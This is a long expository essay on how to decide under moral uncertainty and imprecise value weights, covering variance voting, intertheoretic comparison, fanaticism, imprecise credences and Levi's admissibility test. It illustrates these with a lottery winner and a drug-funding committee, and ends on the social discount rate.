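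When the lottery winner has only two options and takes the variance over those two, the method removes all differences in stakes between the theories. If one option leads by *x* on a theory, each score is *x*/2 from the mean. The variance is therefore *x*²/4, and dividing the scores by *x*/2 to bring it to 1 turns the lead into 2, whatever *x* was. The charity's lead of 990 on the impartial view and the family's lead of 20 on the family view both become 2. Her family's expected lead is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so she should give to her family, whichever scale she started with. With any number of theories, the method selects the option whose supporting theories have more total credence, as My Favourite Option does.

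Baker thinks that giving theories an equal say is often the wrong aim. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe to the global poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion, based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, that teaches people to take it easy. Baker thinks she ought to spend much more time and money on helping the poor than on bowling, because so much more is at stake if Singer is right, whereas normalisation would give the two views equal weight.

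Adding a third option can bring back some information about stakes, but the result is not reassuring, because an option that the lottery winner would never take can reverse her choice between the other two. Suppose she can also burn the money, which scores 0 on both views. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is now about 469 for the impartial scores and about 25 for the family scores. Once she divides the scores by these figures, the charity leads her family by 2.11 on the impartial view and trails by 0.80 on the family view. Weighted by credence, these differences come to 0.84 and 0.48, so she should now give to the charity.

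MacAskill and colleagues tentatively defend taking the variance over the available options, and accept that their account can lead to intransitive choices when the set of options changes. Gustafsson extends his objection to My Favourite Theory to both the Borda rule and variance voting. In his case of the unread paper, the final choice is between two options, so under both rules the reader should follow whichever theory the paper has made more likely. She then does worse in expectation on each theory than if she had always done the opposite. Variance voting therefore makes a choice possible without an exchange rate, but it lacks what made expected choiceworthiness attractive.

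### Where could a common scale come from?

People seem to compare stakes across moral theories. Baker describes an agent with credence one third in Kantian ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, who could tell a lie to avoid some trivial awkwardness. Honesty scores 10 and lying −100 on the Kantian theory, while honesty scores 1 and lying 2 on the utilitarian theory. The expected totals are 4 for honesty and −32 for the lie. The numbers are only illustrative, but many readers will agree that honesty matters more if Kant was right than avoiding awkwardness matters if the utilitarians were. It is hard to explain what would make that judgement correct.

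*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys one family of answers, which looks for something on which the theories agree. Jacob Ross finds a pair of possibilities that is not in dispute and uses the difference in value between them as the common unit. Christian Tarsney looks for a shared source of value. If only pleasure has value on one theory, and both pleasure and beauty have value on another, we can match their scales on pleasure. Andrew Sepielli uses agreement about ratios. If the gap in value between *x* and *y* is twice the gap between *y* and *z* on both theories, he treats the gap between *x* and *y* as equally large on both.

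The lottery winner could apply Ross's method by assuming that the difference in value between giving the money to the charity and burning it is the same on both her views. That difference is 1,000 on the impartial scale and 40 on the other, so she divides the impartial scores by 25. The charity's total is then 40 and her family's is 36.16. If she instead assumed that the difference between giving the money to her family and burning it is the same on both views, she would multiply the impartial scores by 6, and the totals would be 2,424 for the charity and 60 for her family. The two assumptions can't both hold, so she needs a reason for choosing one of the differences as the anchor. Other pairs of theories share nothing that could serve as an anchor. If happiness is the only thing of value on one theory and virtue is the only thing of value on the other, neither theory includes a rate for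 trading happiness against virtue.

Ted Lockhart's proposal needs no anchor. In each decision, he gives every theory the same maximum score for its best available option and the same minimum score for its worst. With two options, this gives the same result as variance voting. The lottery winner's totals are 0.4 for the charity and 0.6 for her family, and she can no longer take account of any difference in stakes between the theories.

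MacAskill and colleagues propose a *universal scale* of choiceworthiness that does not depend on any particular moral theory. MacAskill had earlier compared choiceworthiness with electric charge. The choice to measure charge in coulombs or faradays is arbitrary, but there is a fact about which of two objects has more charge. Similarly, if degrees of choiceworthiness are real, we can treat each theory as a hypothesis about how choiceworthy each option is. Makins notes that defenders of this approach still have to describe the scale adequately and show that it exists.

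With a universal scale, dividing the impartial scores by 100 would produce a rival theory rather than the same theory in different units. On the new theory, the same acts would be right for the same reasons, but everything would matter a hundredth as much. MacAskill and colleagues accept this and hold that every moral theory has such *amplified* versions, one for each positive multiple of its scores. On this view, the reversal in the lottery winner's choice is no stranger than any other case in which a different theory leads to a different choice.

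However, she must now divide her credence among the versions. Baker points out that a theory and its amplifications give the same verdicts for the same reasons and are equally simple, so she has little except raw intuition to go on. Suppose she keeps her credence of 0.6 in the family view and divides the other 0.4 between the original impartial view and the version a hundredth the size. She should give to the charity as long as her credence in the original is above about 0.008. A universal scale makes the calculation meaningful, but the result can depend on very small credences for which she has almost no evidence.

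*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* develops a proposal that Jennifer Carr published in 2020. The proposal spreads credence over hypotheses about the size of an option's "genuine degree of choiceworthiness", whatever that may be, and so avoids comparing complete theories. The decision-maker defines these hypotheses in relation to one another, for example that an act is acceptable but not praiseworthy, wrong but not evil, or monstrous. She then multiplies each possible degree by her credence that it is the true one and adds the results.

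On this approach, the lottery winner might say that there is a 0.6 chance that giving to her family is slightly better and a 0.4 chance that it is very much worse. Dividing the stakes in the second hypothesis by 100 would then change the hypothesis, because "very much worse" is part of its definition. A committee probably thinks more in this way than in terms of complete moral systems. But the lottery winner needs some idea of how large the possible wrong is compared with the possible gain. If she has none, she must spread her credence over many sizes, and the largest may determine her choice.

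The paper calls matching quantitative scales the "easy" problem. In its "hard" problem, the theories do not fix exact scores, perhaps because they only rank options or assign each a range of scores. The paper represents each such theory by a set of scoring functions compatible with it. The decision-maker then has to know which function for one theory goes with which function for the other.

In the paper's example, an agent has equal credence in two theories, each with two acceptable sets of scores. One way of pairing the sets gives expected scores of 4.5 for option A and 1 for option B in one pair, and 0 for A and 2 for B in the other, so each option scores higher once. The other way gives A 2.5 and B 1.5, or A 2 and B 1.5, so A scores higher both times. Neither theory provides a reason to prefer one way of pairing. Including every possible pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can discard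 something the agent knows, such as that an option definitely scores higher under one theory than under the other. Carr's local hypotheses help because the agent can include that relation in the hypothesis.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Once a decision-maker has a common scale, nothing limits how much a large stake can affect the choice. In an example from Baker, an agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory on which one option beats another by 10 to 5, and credence 0.00001 in a theory on which the second option wins by 1,000,000 to 5. The expected totals are about 10 and 15, so she should choose the second option, even though she is almost certain that the theory favoring it is false. Philosophers call this feature *fanaticism*, and they also call the version with finite numbers *swamping*. It is a by-product of the same sensitivity to stakes that led the lottery winner to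 choose the charity.

Infinite scores make matters worse. A natural way to represent an absolute ban on murder is to give murder infinitely negative choiceworthiness. But if a person has some credence in a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some in another on which it is infinitely bad, the option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their rule would fail unless this problem were solved. Replacing ordinary infinity with surreal numbers, which can be added and subtracted sensibly, restores a definite total. However, any ordinary fraction of an infinite surreal number still exceeds every finite number, so the theory with infinite stakes would determine the choice.

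MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same trouble arises with uncertainty about facts. A mugger could promise an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If you maximise expected value, you must hand it over as long as the reward is large enough and you think there is any chance he is telling the truth. They expect whatever solution is best for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. Baker tests this by trying the leading candidates.

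The simplest way to avoid unlimited stakes is to put an upper and a lower limit on choiceworthiness. But we can't choose the limits of other people's theories. A theory that measures an act by the total welfare it produces has no upper limit, because each additional happy person adds as much as the last. A decision-maker with any credence in such a theory still faces unlimited stakes.

The agent could instead leave the theories as they are and limit her own response to them. Baker uses a function that barely alters small scores but flattens out at 100, so that a score of 1,000,000 becomes 100. In the fanatical case, the totals are about 9.97 and 5, and she can follow the moderate theory. This method has a drawback when the stakes are large on every theory. Suppose she has credence 0.49 in a theory on which the first option leads by 100,000 and 0.51 in another on which the second leads by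 10,000. Both leads flatten to about 100, so the totals are 49 and 51 and she should choose the second option, even though the first option's lead is ten times larger and the credences are nearly equal.

Baker adds that an agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether this much caution about risk is appropriate. If she has some credence in the uncapped rule and tries to average over the two rules as she averaged over theories, the enormous stakes return. She could refuse to average and say that one should follow the correct decision rule, even when unsure which it is. Harman and Weatherson take this position about morality, so someone who rejects their view needs to explain why it holds for decision rules but not for morality. Baker leaves open the possibility that it does.

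Another candidate is Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which lets a cautious agent give less weight to the chance of a better outcome. In one of Buchak's examples, the agent squares the probability, so a half chance of 10 units is worth 2.5. Squaring reduces the weight of the fanatical theory from one in a hundred thousand to one in ten billion, which is enough to keep it from deciding the agent's choice in Baker's case. But if the fanatical theory scored its favoured option at a hundred billion instead of a million, that option would be worth about 15 again. Only a rule that treats small enough probabilities as zero would prevent this for every score, and such a rule would also treat a near-certain gain of a penny with a tiny chance of doom as just a gain of a penny.

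Some decision theorists would let the agent ignore any possibility that she knows to be false, even if she still has some credence in it. This may let her dismiss the mugger's claim. Baker doubts that we know enough ethics to dismiss moral theories this way, since we do not know that every form of absolutism is false, or that the distant future does not matter enormously. Amplified theories are even harder to exclude. If an agent rejects a theory because its stakes are just large enough to count as fanatical, she could easily have rejected a version with slightly smaller stakes on the same grounds, even though that version would not have been fanatical, so her judgement at the boundary is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

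Variance voting prevents fanaticism, but only by giving theories equal influence, so Dudeism has as much influence as Singer's view. One could also accept fanaticism and act on it. Baker thinks this would mean searching theology and mysticism for the theory with the highest order of infinity, then having to live by it. He doesn't call expected choiceworthiness false, but he considers its fanaticism a serious disadvantage compared with rivals such as My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of theories.

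The fanaticism objection has less force when all the serious theories have broadly similar stakes, as they probably do for the drug committee. If its members have written down their credences and scores separately, they can check this by removing every theory with a credence below, say, 0.01 and seeing whether the choice changes. If it does, they need a principled answer to fanaticism, which this check doesn't provide.

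### Is there such a thing as expected choiceworthiness?

Côté (2023) objects more broadly in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He claims to show that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also claims that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

MacAskill and colleagues, who defend the rule, already accept part of this. They apply it only where the expectation exists, and they agree that theories without quantities, without a common scale or with conflicting infinities do not yield one. Once the lottery winner has two theories, four finite scores and an exchange rate, her totals of 424 and 40 are well defined. Côté's result therefore has to concern the wider range of theories that a person might be obliged to consider, and its practical importance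 depends on whether she must consider them all.

A decision-maker may not need complete moral theories. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2020), let partial views and single moral claims take the place of theories in the calculation, and Carr does without complete theories entirely. A committee could similarly average over a few hypotheses about how strong a claim the sickest patients have. Whether this avoids Côté's argument depends on whether his minimal definition of a theory also covers these partial views and single claims.

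His second claim is more threatening, because switching to the Borda rule or variance voting would not avoid the problem. For the same reason, it is no reason to prefer a rival rule. If every rule gives pathological results in some cases, we have to ask which pathologies a decision-maker is likely to meet, and the examples above suggest that the answer will vary with the decision. Harman and Weatherson could welcome this result, since they deny that there is any such rule.

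### Asking what the agent would want

Makins thinks that three of the main difficulties have a common source. Some theories provide no numbers, those that do may have no common scale, and one theory's scores may swamp all the others. In each case the trouble comes from taking the numbers in the sum directly from the moral theories. He proposes that the decision-maker should instead ask how much she would desire each option, supposing that a given theory were true. If *d*(A|T₁) stands for the strength of her desire for A on the supposition that T₁ is true, the expected desirability of A is

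ED(A) = P(T₁)*d*(A|T₁) + P(T₂)*d*(A|T₂) + … + P(Tₙ)*d*(A|Tₙ),

and she should choose the option for which this is highest.

The lottery winner's desires may reflect her own interests and attachments as well as the moral theory. Suppose that when she imagines the impartial view is true, she desires giving to the charity at 50 and to her family at 30. When she imagines the family view is true, she desires them at 20 and 60. Giving to the charity then has an expected desirability of 20 + 12 = 32, and giving to her family has an expected desirability of 12 + 36 = 48, so she should give to her family. Another winner with the same credences, whose desires matched the original scores exactly, should give to the charity.

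This method works with theories that contain no numbers. Makins considers whether to tell a friend that he sings terribly. He takes seriously both the view that he should do whatever makes the friend happiest and the commandment against bearing false witness. The commandment does not assign a score to lying, or even rank the options. But a person can suppose that it is binding and consider how much he would then want to obey it, much as people already weigh the convenience of a flight against its effect on the climate.

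The scale problem disappears because all the numbers measure the strength of one person's desires. Richard Bradley has argued that this kind of comparison is confused. On his view, we can compare options under the same supposition but not options under different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, not one of the things we evaluate. Makins answers with an example of Bradley's own, a person who finds going to the beach desirable if the day is sunny and not at all desirable if it is rainy. He adds that we have no trouble making such comparisons between beliefs, as when we ask whether rain in London, given that it is raining in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test.

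As for swamping, a person need not desire an option a million times more strongly because a theory scores it a million times higher. Someone with extreme enough desires will still choose as an improbable theory recommends, but Makins sees nothing wrong with this if the desires are really hers. *Strong motivational internalism* is the view that judging an act to be right necessarily produces an overriding motivation to do it. The defence fails if this view is true, but Makins replies that anyone who holds it should not be troubled by swamping.

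However, the rule no longer tells a person what to do out of concern for morality alone. Makins offers it as an account of *instrumental rationality*, which concerns how well people's choices serve their ends, whatever those ends are. A lottery winner who would not care about strangers even if the impartial view were true can ignore them without being irrational in this sense, though Makins grants that she may still deserve moral criticism. But the rule is least useful to the conscientious person, who needed a rule for moral uncertainty because she wants to act rightly and does not know how. If she wants her desires to be as strong as morality warrants, she has to know how much more is at stake on one theory than on the other, which is the comparison she was hoping to avoid. She is also open to swamping again, because she would desire an option enormously on any theory that made it enormously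 important.

The drug committee would have a further difficulty because it has no single set of desires, and its members' attachments are not obviously a proper basis for spending public money. Under Makins's rule, a member who would care little about the sickest patients even if they had a special claim could rationally give that claim little weight. The patients could fairly object that the strength of their claim does not depend on how much she would care about it.

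## What can be done when trade-offs between values have no exact number?

The committee members who did not know how much severity should count treated every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which let them calculate an average. Suppose that after discussion they agree only that *w*, the weight on severity, lies between 0.5 and 0.8. None of them can defend an exact figure or say that one part of the range is more likely than another, so any average would depend on a number they had made up. They can instead keep the whole range and check which choices it supports. A person can do the same with her credences in moral theories.

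### Ranges of credence and ranges of weight

An *imprecise credence* is a belief state modeled by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee inside one person. Each member has exact credences that fit the evidence, and together they represent the person's beliefs.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example that makes using a range instead of an exact number attractive, although he rejects the idea. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object is toothpaste? Your evidence seems too thin to support 54 per cent over any other exact figure, and a range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest.

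Ranges can also represent differences that a single number can't. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both report 0.5 for heads. With sets of functions, the person who saw the tosses still has 0.5, while the other can have the whole range from 0 to 1. This is close to what Smith called robustness, but the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how much evidence a person has. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, a person's range may be wide even though she has plenty of evidence.

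A committee can sometimes make a definite choice even if its credence is imprecise. Suppose its credence in T1, on which only total benefit matters, could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. If A leads by 10 on T1 and B leads by 10 on T2, A's expected lead is between 2 and 8, so the committee should fund A whatever its credence within that range. If B instead leads by 50 on T2, A's expected lead is between −14 and 4, so the better option depends on where in the range the credence lies.

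Listing a separate range for each theory can lose information that the set of credence functions contains. Suppose an official has credence one third in T1 and two thirds in the claim that the sickest come first, but cannot divide the two thirds between two explanations of that claim. Her credence in each explanation runs from 0 to two thirds, but in every function in her set the two credences add up to two thirds. If both explanations put B ahead by the same amount, the division therefore makes no difference. A reader who saw only the two ranges might think that both credences could be 0 at the same time.

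Imprecise value weights describe people who are sure of their values but have no exact rate for trading one against another. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with two explanations: people may not have time to reconcile their values, or there may be no unique rate to find. They add that on some ethical theories it would be wrong to apply a rate even if one existed. Kantians, for example, hold that treating a person as having a price violates her dignity.

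### Levi's procedure for unresolved conflict

Levi denies that people always have a single ranking of their values. He thinks they often have to act before they have balanced those values, and that a rational act need only be *admissible*, not optimal. To find the admissible options, a decision-maker lists the values at stake and considers every weighted mixture of them, where the weights are 0 or more and add up to 1. She keeps each option that scores highest on at least one mixture. If several remain, she applies a *second-order value*, a further consideration for choosing among them, and she can repeat this step with others.

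The drug committee has already ruled out weights on severity below 0.5 and above 0.8, so it needs to consider only those in between. Suppose A scores 10 on patients helped and 4 on severity, while B scores 3 and 7, which keeps their leads at 7 and 3. If *w* is the weight on severity, A's overall score is 10(1 − *w*) + 4*w*, or 10 − 6*w*, and B's is 3(1 − *w*) + 7*w*, or 3 + 4*w*. At a weight of 0.5, A is ahead by 7 to 5. At 0.8, B is ahead by 6.2 to 5.2. A's lead falls from +2 to −1 across the range, reaching zero at 0.7. Both options are admissible because each scores higher at some of the remaining weights.

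The members might then ask which decision would be easier to reverse. If the contract for A lasts one year and the contract for B lasts five, they have a reason to fund A that does not depend on how much severity counts. A second-order value helps only if it is separate in this way, because asking again how much the sickest matter would require the weight that the members have just said they cannot supply.

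Two admissible options need not be equally good. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi describes someone who owes a debt and could repay it in cash or by cheque. Given his obligation, paying by cheque is better than not paying, but the obligation does not determine how cash and cheque compare.

### Other rules for the same range

There are several alternatives to Levi's test. Under *maximality*, a decision-maker excludes an option only if one other option scores higher on every weighting. Under the *best-worst-case* rule, she chooses the option whose lowest score across the range of weightings is highest. Under *minimax regret*, she calculates each option's regret at each weighting, which is how far it scores below the best option available, and chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

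If A and B are the only options, maximality permits both, as Levi's test does. The other two rules favour A. A's lowest score is 5.2 and B's is 5, so A has the better worst case. The committee's greatest regret is 1 if it funds A (at a weight of 0.8) and 2 if it funds B (at a weight of 0.5).

These recommendations for A depend on details that the members may find hard to defend. Suppose they measured severity from a different baseline, which subtracted 2 from both drugs' severity scores. A's overall lead would still run from +2 to −1, but its lowest score would be 3.6, against 4 for B, so the best-worst-case rule would now favour B. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences between options, but it is sensitive to the ends of the range. If the upper limit were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the greatest regret for A would be 2.5, and minimax regret would favour B.

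With two options, minimax regret also gives the same choice here as setting the weight to 0.65, the midpoint of the range. This holds whenever one option's lead over the other changes at a constant rate as the weight changes. A committee that uses the rule to avoid naming an exact weight therefore makes the same choice as if it had named the midpoint.

The rules' results differ even more when there is a third option. Suppose the committee could also fund C, a programme for a few gravely ill patients that scores 0 on patients helped and 9.5 on severity.

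| Option | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.8 | Best on some weighting? | Permitted by maximality? | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5.2 | Yes | Yes | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 5 | 6.2 | No | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4.75 | 7.6 | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 2.25 |

A is now best at weights below about 0.65 and C is best above that, so B is not best at any weight and Levi's test excludes it. Maximality still permits B, because B beats A at weights above 0.7 and beats C at weights below about 0.55. Under minimax regret, the committee should choose B, although it should have chosen A when C was not available.

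Levi emphasises in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that one cannot always evaluate a choice by comparing options two at a time. B does well enough in each such comparison, but there is no weight at which it is the best use of the money. Assigning probabilities to the weights would not make B the best option, because each option's expected score depends only on the average weight. The case for B is that it is never more than 2 points behind the best option, which may matter to a committee that especially wants to avoid a large mistake.

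Van Capelleveen's (2022) thesis, *Effective Altruism and Decision-Making for the Clueless*, gives a similar example with imprecise credences. Nina is choosing between three charities, and her set contains two credence functions. The Against Malaria Foundation has an expected value of 7.5 on the first function and 8 on the second. Animal Charity Evaluators has 7.8 and 7.2, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund has 7.6 on both. It has the best worst case, but it is not best on either function, so Nina could not choose it under Levi's test. Under minimax regret she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, because its expected value is never more than 0.3 below that of the best option.

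Nina might try to weigh the decision rules themselves, as one can weigh moral theories. But she would need another rule to combine them, and could be unsure about that one too. According to van Capelleveen, no single higher-order rule is right for every case, and an endless series of them can fail to settle whether any option is permissible. He concludes that uncertainty about these rules should not affect the decision.

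### How much of the range favours each option?

Levi's test does not distinguish an option that is best on nearly every weighting from one that is best only at the edge of the range. The operations researchers Risto Lahdelma and Pekka Salminen helped develop a method that does, called *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*. An analyst assumes a probability distribution, often a uniform one, over the weights the decision-makers might hold, rather than asking them for exact weights. She then calculates the share of weights on which each option comes first, called its *acceptability index*. She also averages the weights that favour each option to describe the priorities of a typical supporter. The method can also allow for uncertainty about the facts by letting the options' scores vary.

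In the original choice between A and B, A is best at weights from 0.5 to 0.7, two thirds of the range, and B is best on the remaining third. The weights that favour A average 0.6, and those that favour B average 0.75. A member who could not name a weight herself may still be able to say which of these averages is closer to her view. If C is also available, A is best on about 48 per cent of the range, C on about 52 per cent and B on none of it.

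Like the chair's 0.7, the figure of two thirds does not show how much is at stake, and it should not be read as the committee's confidence that A is better. It also depends on how the members express the trade-off. If they state the same range as a ratio of the weight on severity to the weight on patients, it runs from 1 to 4, and the choice between A and B changes at 7 to 3, or about 2.33. If the analyst spreads probability evenly over these ratios, only 44 per cent of the range favours A.

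The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general argument of this kind by Chandler. A quantity and its reciprocal can describe the same thing, but a probability distribution that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other. Levi's test avoids this problem because it uses no distribution over the weights. An analyst who reports acceptability indices should therefore also report the range and the weight at which the choice changes, since these describe the same trade-off on either scale.

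### When neither option is better

Two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. An indifferent person has judged the options equally preferable, while an undecided person has made no such judgement.

We can test for the difference by slightly improving one option. Suppose A+ is a version of A that helps a few more patients, so it scores 11 on patients helped instead of 10. A+ is better than A on every weighting. Its lead over B ranges from 2.5 to −0.8 depending on the weighting, so B is still admissible. If A and B had been equally good, the improvement would have made A+ better than B.

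Ruth Chang argues that some options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. In *Modeling Parity and Incomparability*, Rabinowicz distinguishes parity from incomparability by which preferences a person can rationally have. Roughly, she can rationally prefer either of two options that are on a par, but if they are incomparable in his stricter sense, she cannot rationally prefer one or be indifferent between them. The drug committee's situation looks more like parity, since each member could reasonably adopt a weight that favours A or one that favours B.

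Caspar Hare's *opaque sweetening* case shows that it can be hard to say what follows from having no preference. In a version adapted to the committee, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two sealed boxes will hold the funding for A and which the funding for B. She then adds a grant to the right-hand box that is too small to make either option better than the other. The committee must take one box without knowing how the coin landed.

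Each box has an even chance of containing either drug, and the right-hand one also has the grant, so it seems obvious that the committee should take it. But the members know that if they looked inside, they would see either A beside B with a grant, or B beside A with a grant, and would have no preference in either case, which suggests they should have none now. Levi's test supports taking the grant if the members apply it to the boxes, because the two boxes have the same average score before the grant on every weighting, and the grant makes the right-hand box better. If they apply the test to the contents after each possible toss, it permits either box. The argument for the grant seems stronger, because the members have to choose between the boxes, and no weighting in their range favours the one on the left.

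Incomparability might also spread from one theory to a whole decision. MacAskill (2014) calls this the problem of *infectious incomparability* in *Normative Uncertainty*. Suppose a committee has credence 0.99 in a theory on which A is ahead of B by 10, and 0.01 in a theory on which A and B are incomparable. A's expected lead is undefined because the second theory gives no number to multiply by 0.01. If people should have at least a little credence in such theories, they might hardly ever be able to use expected choiceworthiness to decide what to do.

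A range can be enough to settle the choice. Suppose the theory with incomparable options allows anything from a lead of 40 for A to a lead of 40 for B. A's expected lead then runs from 9.5 to 10.3, so the committee should fund A. The choice would become open only if the theory allowed B to lead by more than 990. However, if the theory sets no limit on either lead, even a tiny credence in it leaves the choice open, much as a tiny credence in a theory with unlimited stakes can decide it.

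Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the dominant accounts cannot be applied to someone with credence in an indeterminate theory of value. On their account, permissible options maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences. This broadly resembles Levi's test, with permissible preferences in place of permissible weights.

### Is it irrational to leave a range open?

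Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have exact credences, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on imprecise ones. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose credence that it will rain tomorrow is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. She knows that she is about to be offered two bets, one after the other, and that her opinion about the rain will not change in between. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5.

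A person with an exact credence in rain should take the dry bet if that credence is below 0.6 and the rain bet if it is above 0.4, so she always has reason to take at least one. If her credence instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in the range but not at others. A permissive rule such as Levi's can therefore allow her to refuse both bets, even though she would have been better off taking both, whether or not it rained.

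In this case she misses a sure gain, but the same freedom can lead to a sure loss when the range covers value weights. Suppose the committee has provisionally funded A+. It may switch to B, which is better than A+ at a weight of 0.8, and then to the original A, which is better than B at a weight of 0.5. Each switch is admissible, but the committee ends up with A, which is worse than A+ at every weight.

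Elga considers several ways of ruling out such sequences. The person offered the bets could act as if her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of her range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would have to be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga asks how evidence too thin to fix an exact credence could fix an exact price. His objection also applies to minimax regret when that rule amounts to using the midpoint.

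Another proposal is that refusing the dry bet should narrow her credence in rain to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that she takes the rain bet next. Elga replies that her own choice is not evidence about the weather, and that by the proposal's reasoning she would also become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

She could also leave her credence unchanged and plan to make later choices that fit the earlier one. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case Sally refuses the dry bet and is then offered the rain bet, and in another she is offered only the rain bet. From then on, her possible gains and losses are the same in both cases, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to take the rain bet in one and let her refuse it in the other. He makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of choices.

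This objection is weaker against a public committee, because a committee may care about more than results. Its members may think they owe it to patients to treat similar cases alike, and Elga accepts that a person has a reason to keep to a plan if she finds breaking it undesirable.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga also retracted part of his argument. He had said that the best-worst-case rule can permit someone to refuse both bets. But suppose her credence in rain ranges from 0 to 1 and she expects to follow the rule at each step. If she takes the dry bet, she will then take the rain bet, because that guarantees $5. If she refuses the dry bet, she will also refuse the rain bet, because on its own it could lose her $10. She can foresee this, so she should take the dry bet. Sahlin and Weirich defend the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*. However, the rule sometimes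 requires a person to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They think a legitimate rule may permit someone to refuse both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no goods are incommensurable.

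Sarah Moss compares Elga's case with a moral dilemma. On her account, what an imprecise believer should do depends partly on which exact credence she identifies with when she acts, and her set of functions does not determine which one that is. The believer might identify with a credence of 0.7 when she refuses the dry bet and 0.3 when she refuses the rain bet, having changed her mind in between, as someone torn between two duties might. This helps explain why each refusal can look reasonable by itself even though refusing both looks foolish. The account is less helpful to the drug committee if it goes from A+ to B to A, because the patients are worse off whatever its members identified with at each step.

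In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Susanna Rinard bases her answer on a theory of vagueness. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every probability function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible on every function. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Refusing both bets in Elga's example is determinately impermissible, because at least one refusal is a mistake on every function. It is indeterminate whether either refusal is permissible by itself, because the only mistake is refusing the dry bet if the probability of rain is below 0.4, and refusing the rain bet if it is above 0.6. The verdict on the rain bet is the same whether or not Sally has already refused the dry bet, so her case is not a counterexample.

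Rinard's answer fits the idea that evidence can leave a question unsettled, but it is less useful in practice than Levi's. Under Levi's test, the drug committee may fund either drug. Under Rinard's rule, it is indeterminate whether the committee may fund drug A, and likewise for drug B, but it still has to fund one of them.

### When is a set of permitted options useful guidance?

A committee that starts with twelve proposals and finds that only two are admissible can reject the other ten without agreeing on an exact weight. The procedure helps the drug committee much less, since it began with two options and still has both. But the committee has learned that its choice depends on whether the weight on severity is above or below 0.7, which gives the members a more definite question to discuss.

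The range needs as much justification as an exact weight would. Members who don't want to take a position may refuse to rule out any weight, which easily makes nearly every option admissible. Ranges also don't remove the problem of false precision, since someone can always ask why the upper limit is 0.8 and not 0.81. Under Levi's test, any upper limit above 0.7 gives the same result for the choice between A and B. The limit matters more under minimax regret, where funding A is right only if the limit is below 0.9.

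A permitted set is often enough for someone making a private choice. A donor who finds two charities admissible can give to either without having to justify her choice to the other. But a public committee has to explain its decision to the patients whose drug it does not fund. Telling them that both choices were permissible only shows that the decision was not irrational. The committee still needs a second-order value or a fair procedure to explain why they, rather than other patients, lost out.

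It should also record the reason it used and follow it in later decisions unless it has grounds to change. Otherwise it could favour one group of patients this year and the other next year, or switch back and forth until it ended up with a worse option than the one it started with.

The members may be able to avoid the question of weights by looking more closely at their options. London and Mohseni point out that Levi treats the values as fixed and looks only for the weights between them, whereas describing an option in more detail can reveal a version that is best on every weighting. A version of A that reserved some places for the sickest would do this if it still scored 10 on patients helped and matched B's 7 on severity. If the members can find no such version and share no second-order value, they could draw lots. This would give both groups of patients a chance of treatment, and the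 committee would not have to claim to have found a reason to prefer one of them.

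## What is lost when disagreement between people is reduced to one verdict?

A committee that reaches a unanimous verdict may be just as divided as one that openly admits its disagreement by drawing lots, because people can support the same choice for conflicting reasons. A real case from climate policy is the *social discount rate*, the percentage by which a government reduces the value of a cost or benefit for each year it lies in the future. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years counts for about $138,000 today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only $52,000 at 3 per cent.

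### Two per cent, for different reasons

Economists often calculate the rate with a formula called the simple Ramsey rule:

r = d + e × g.

Here *g* is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. Pure time preference, *d*, is the rate at which we discount people's well-being only because it comes later. Aversion to inequality, *e*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *e* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if *e* is 2, a quarter as much. The value of *g* is a forecast, while *d* and *e* are largely ethical judgements.

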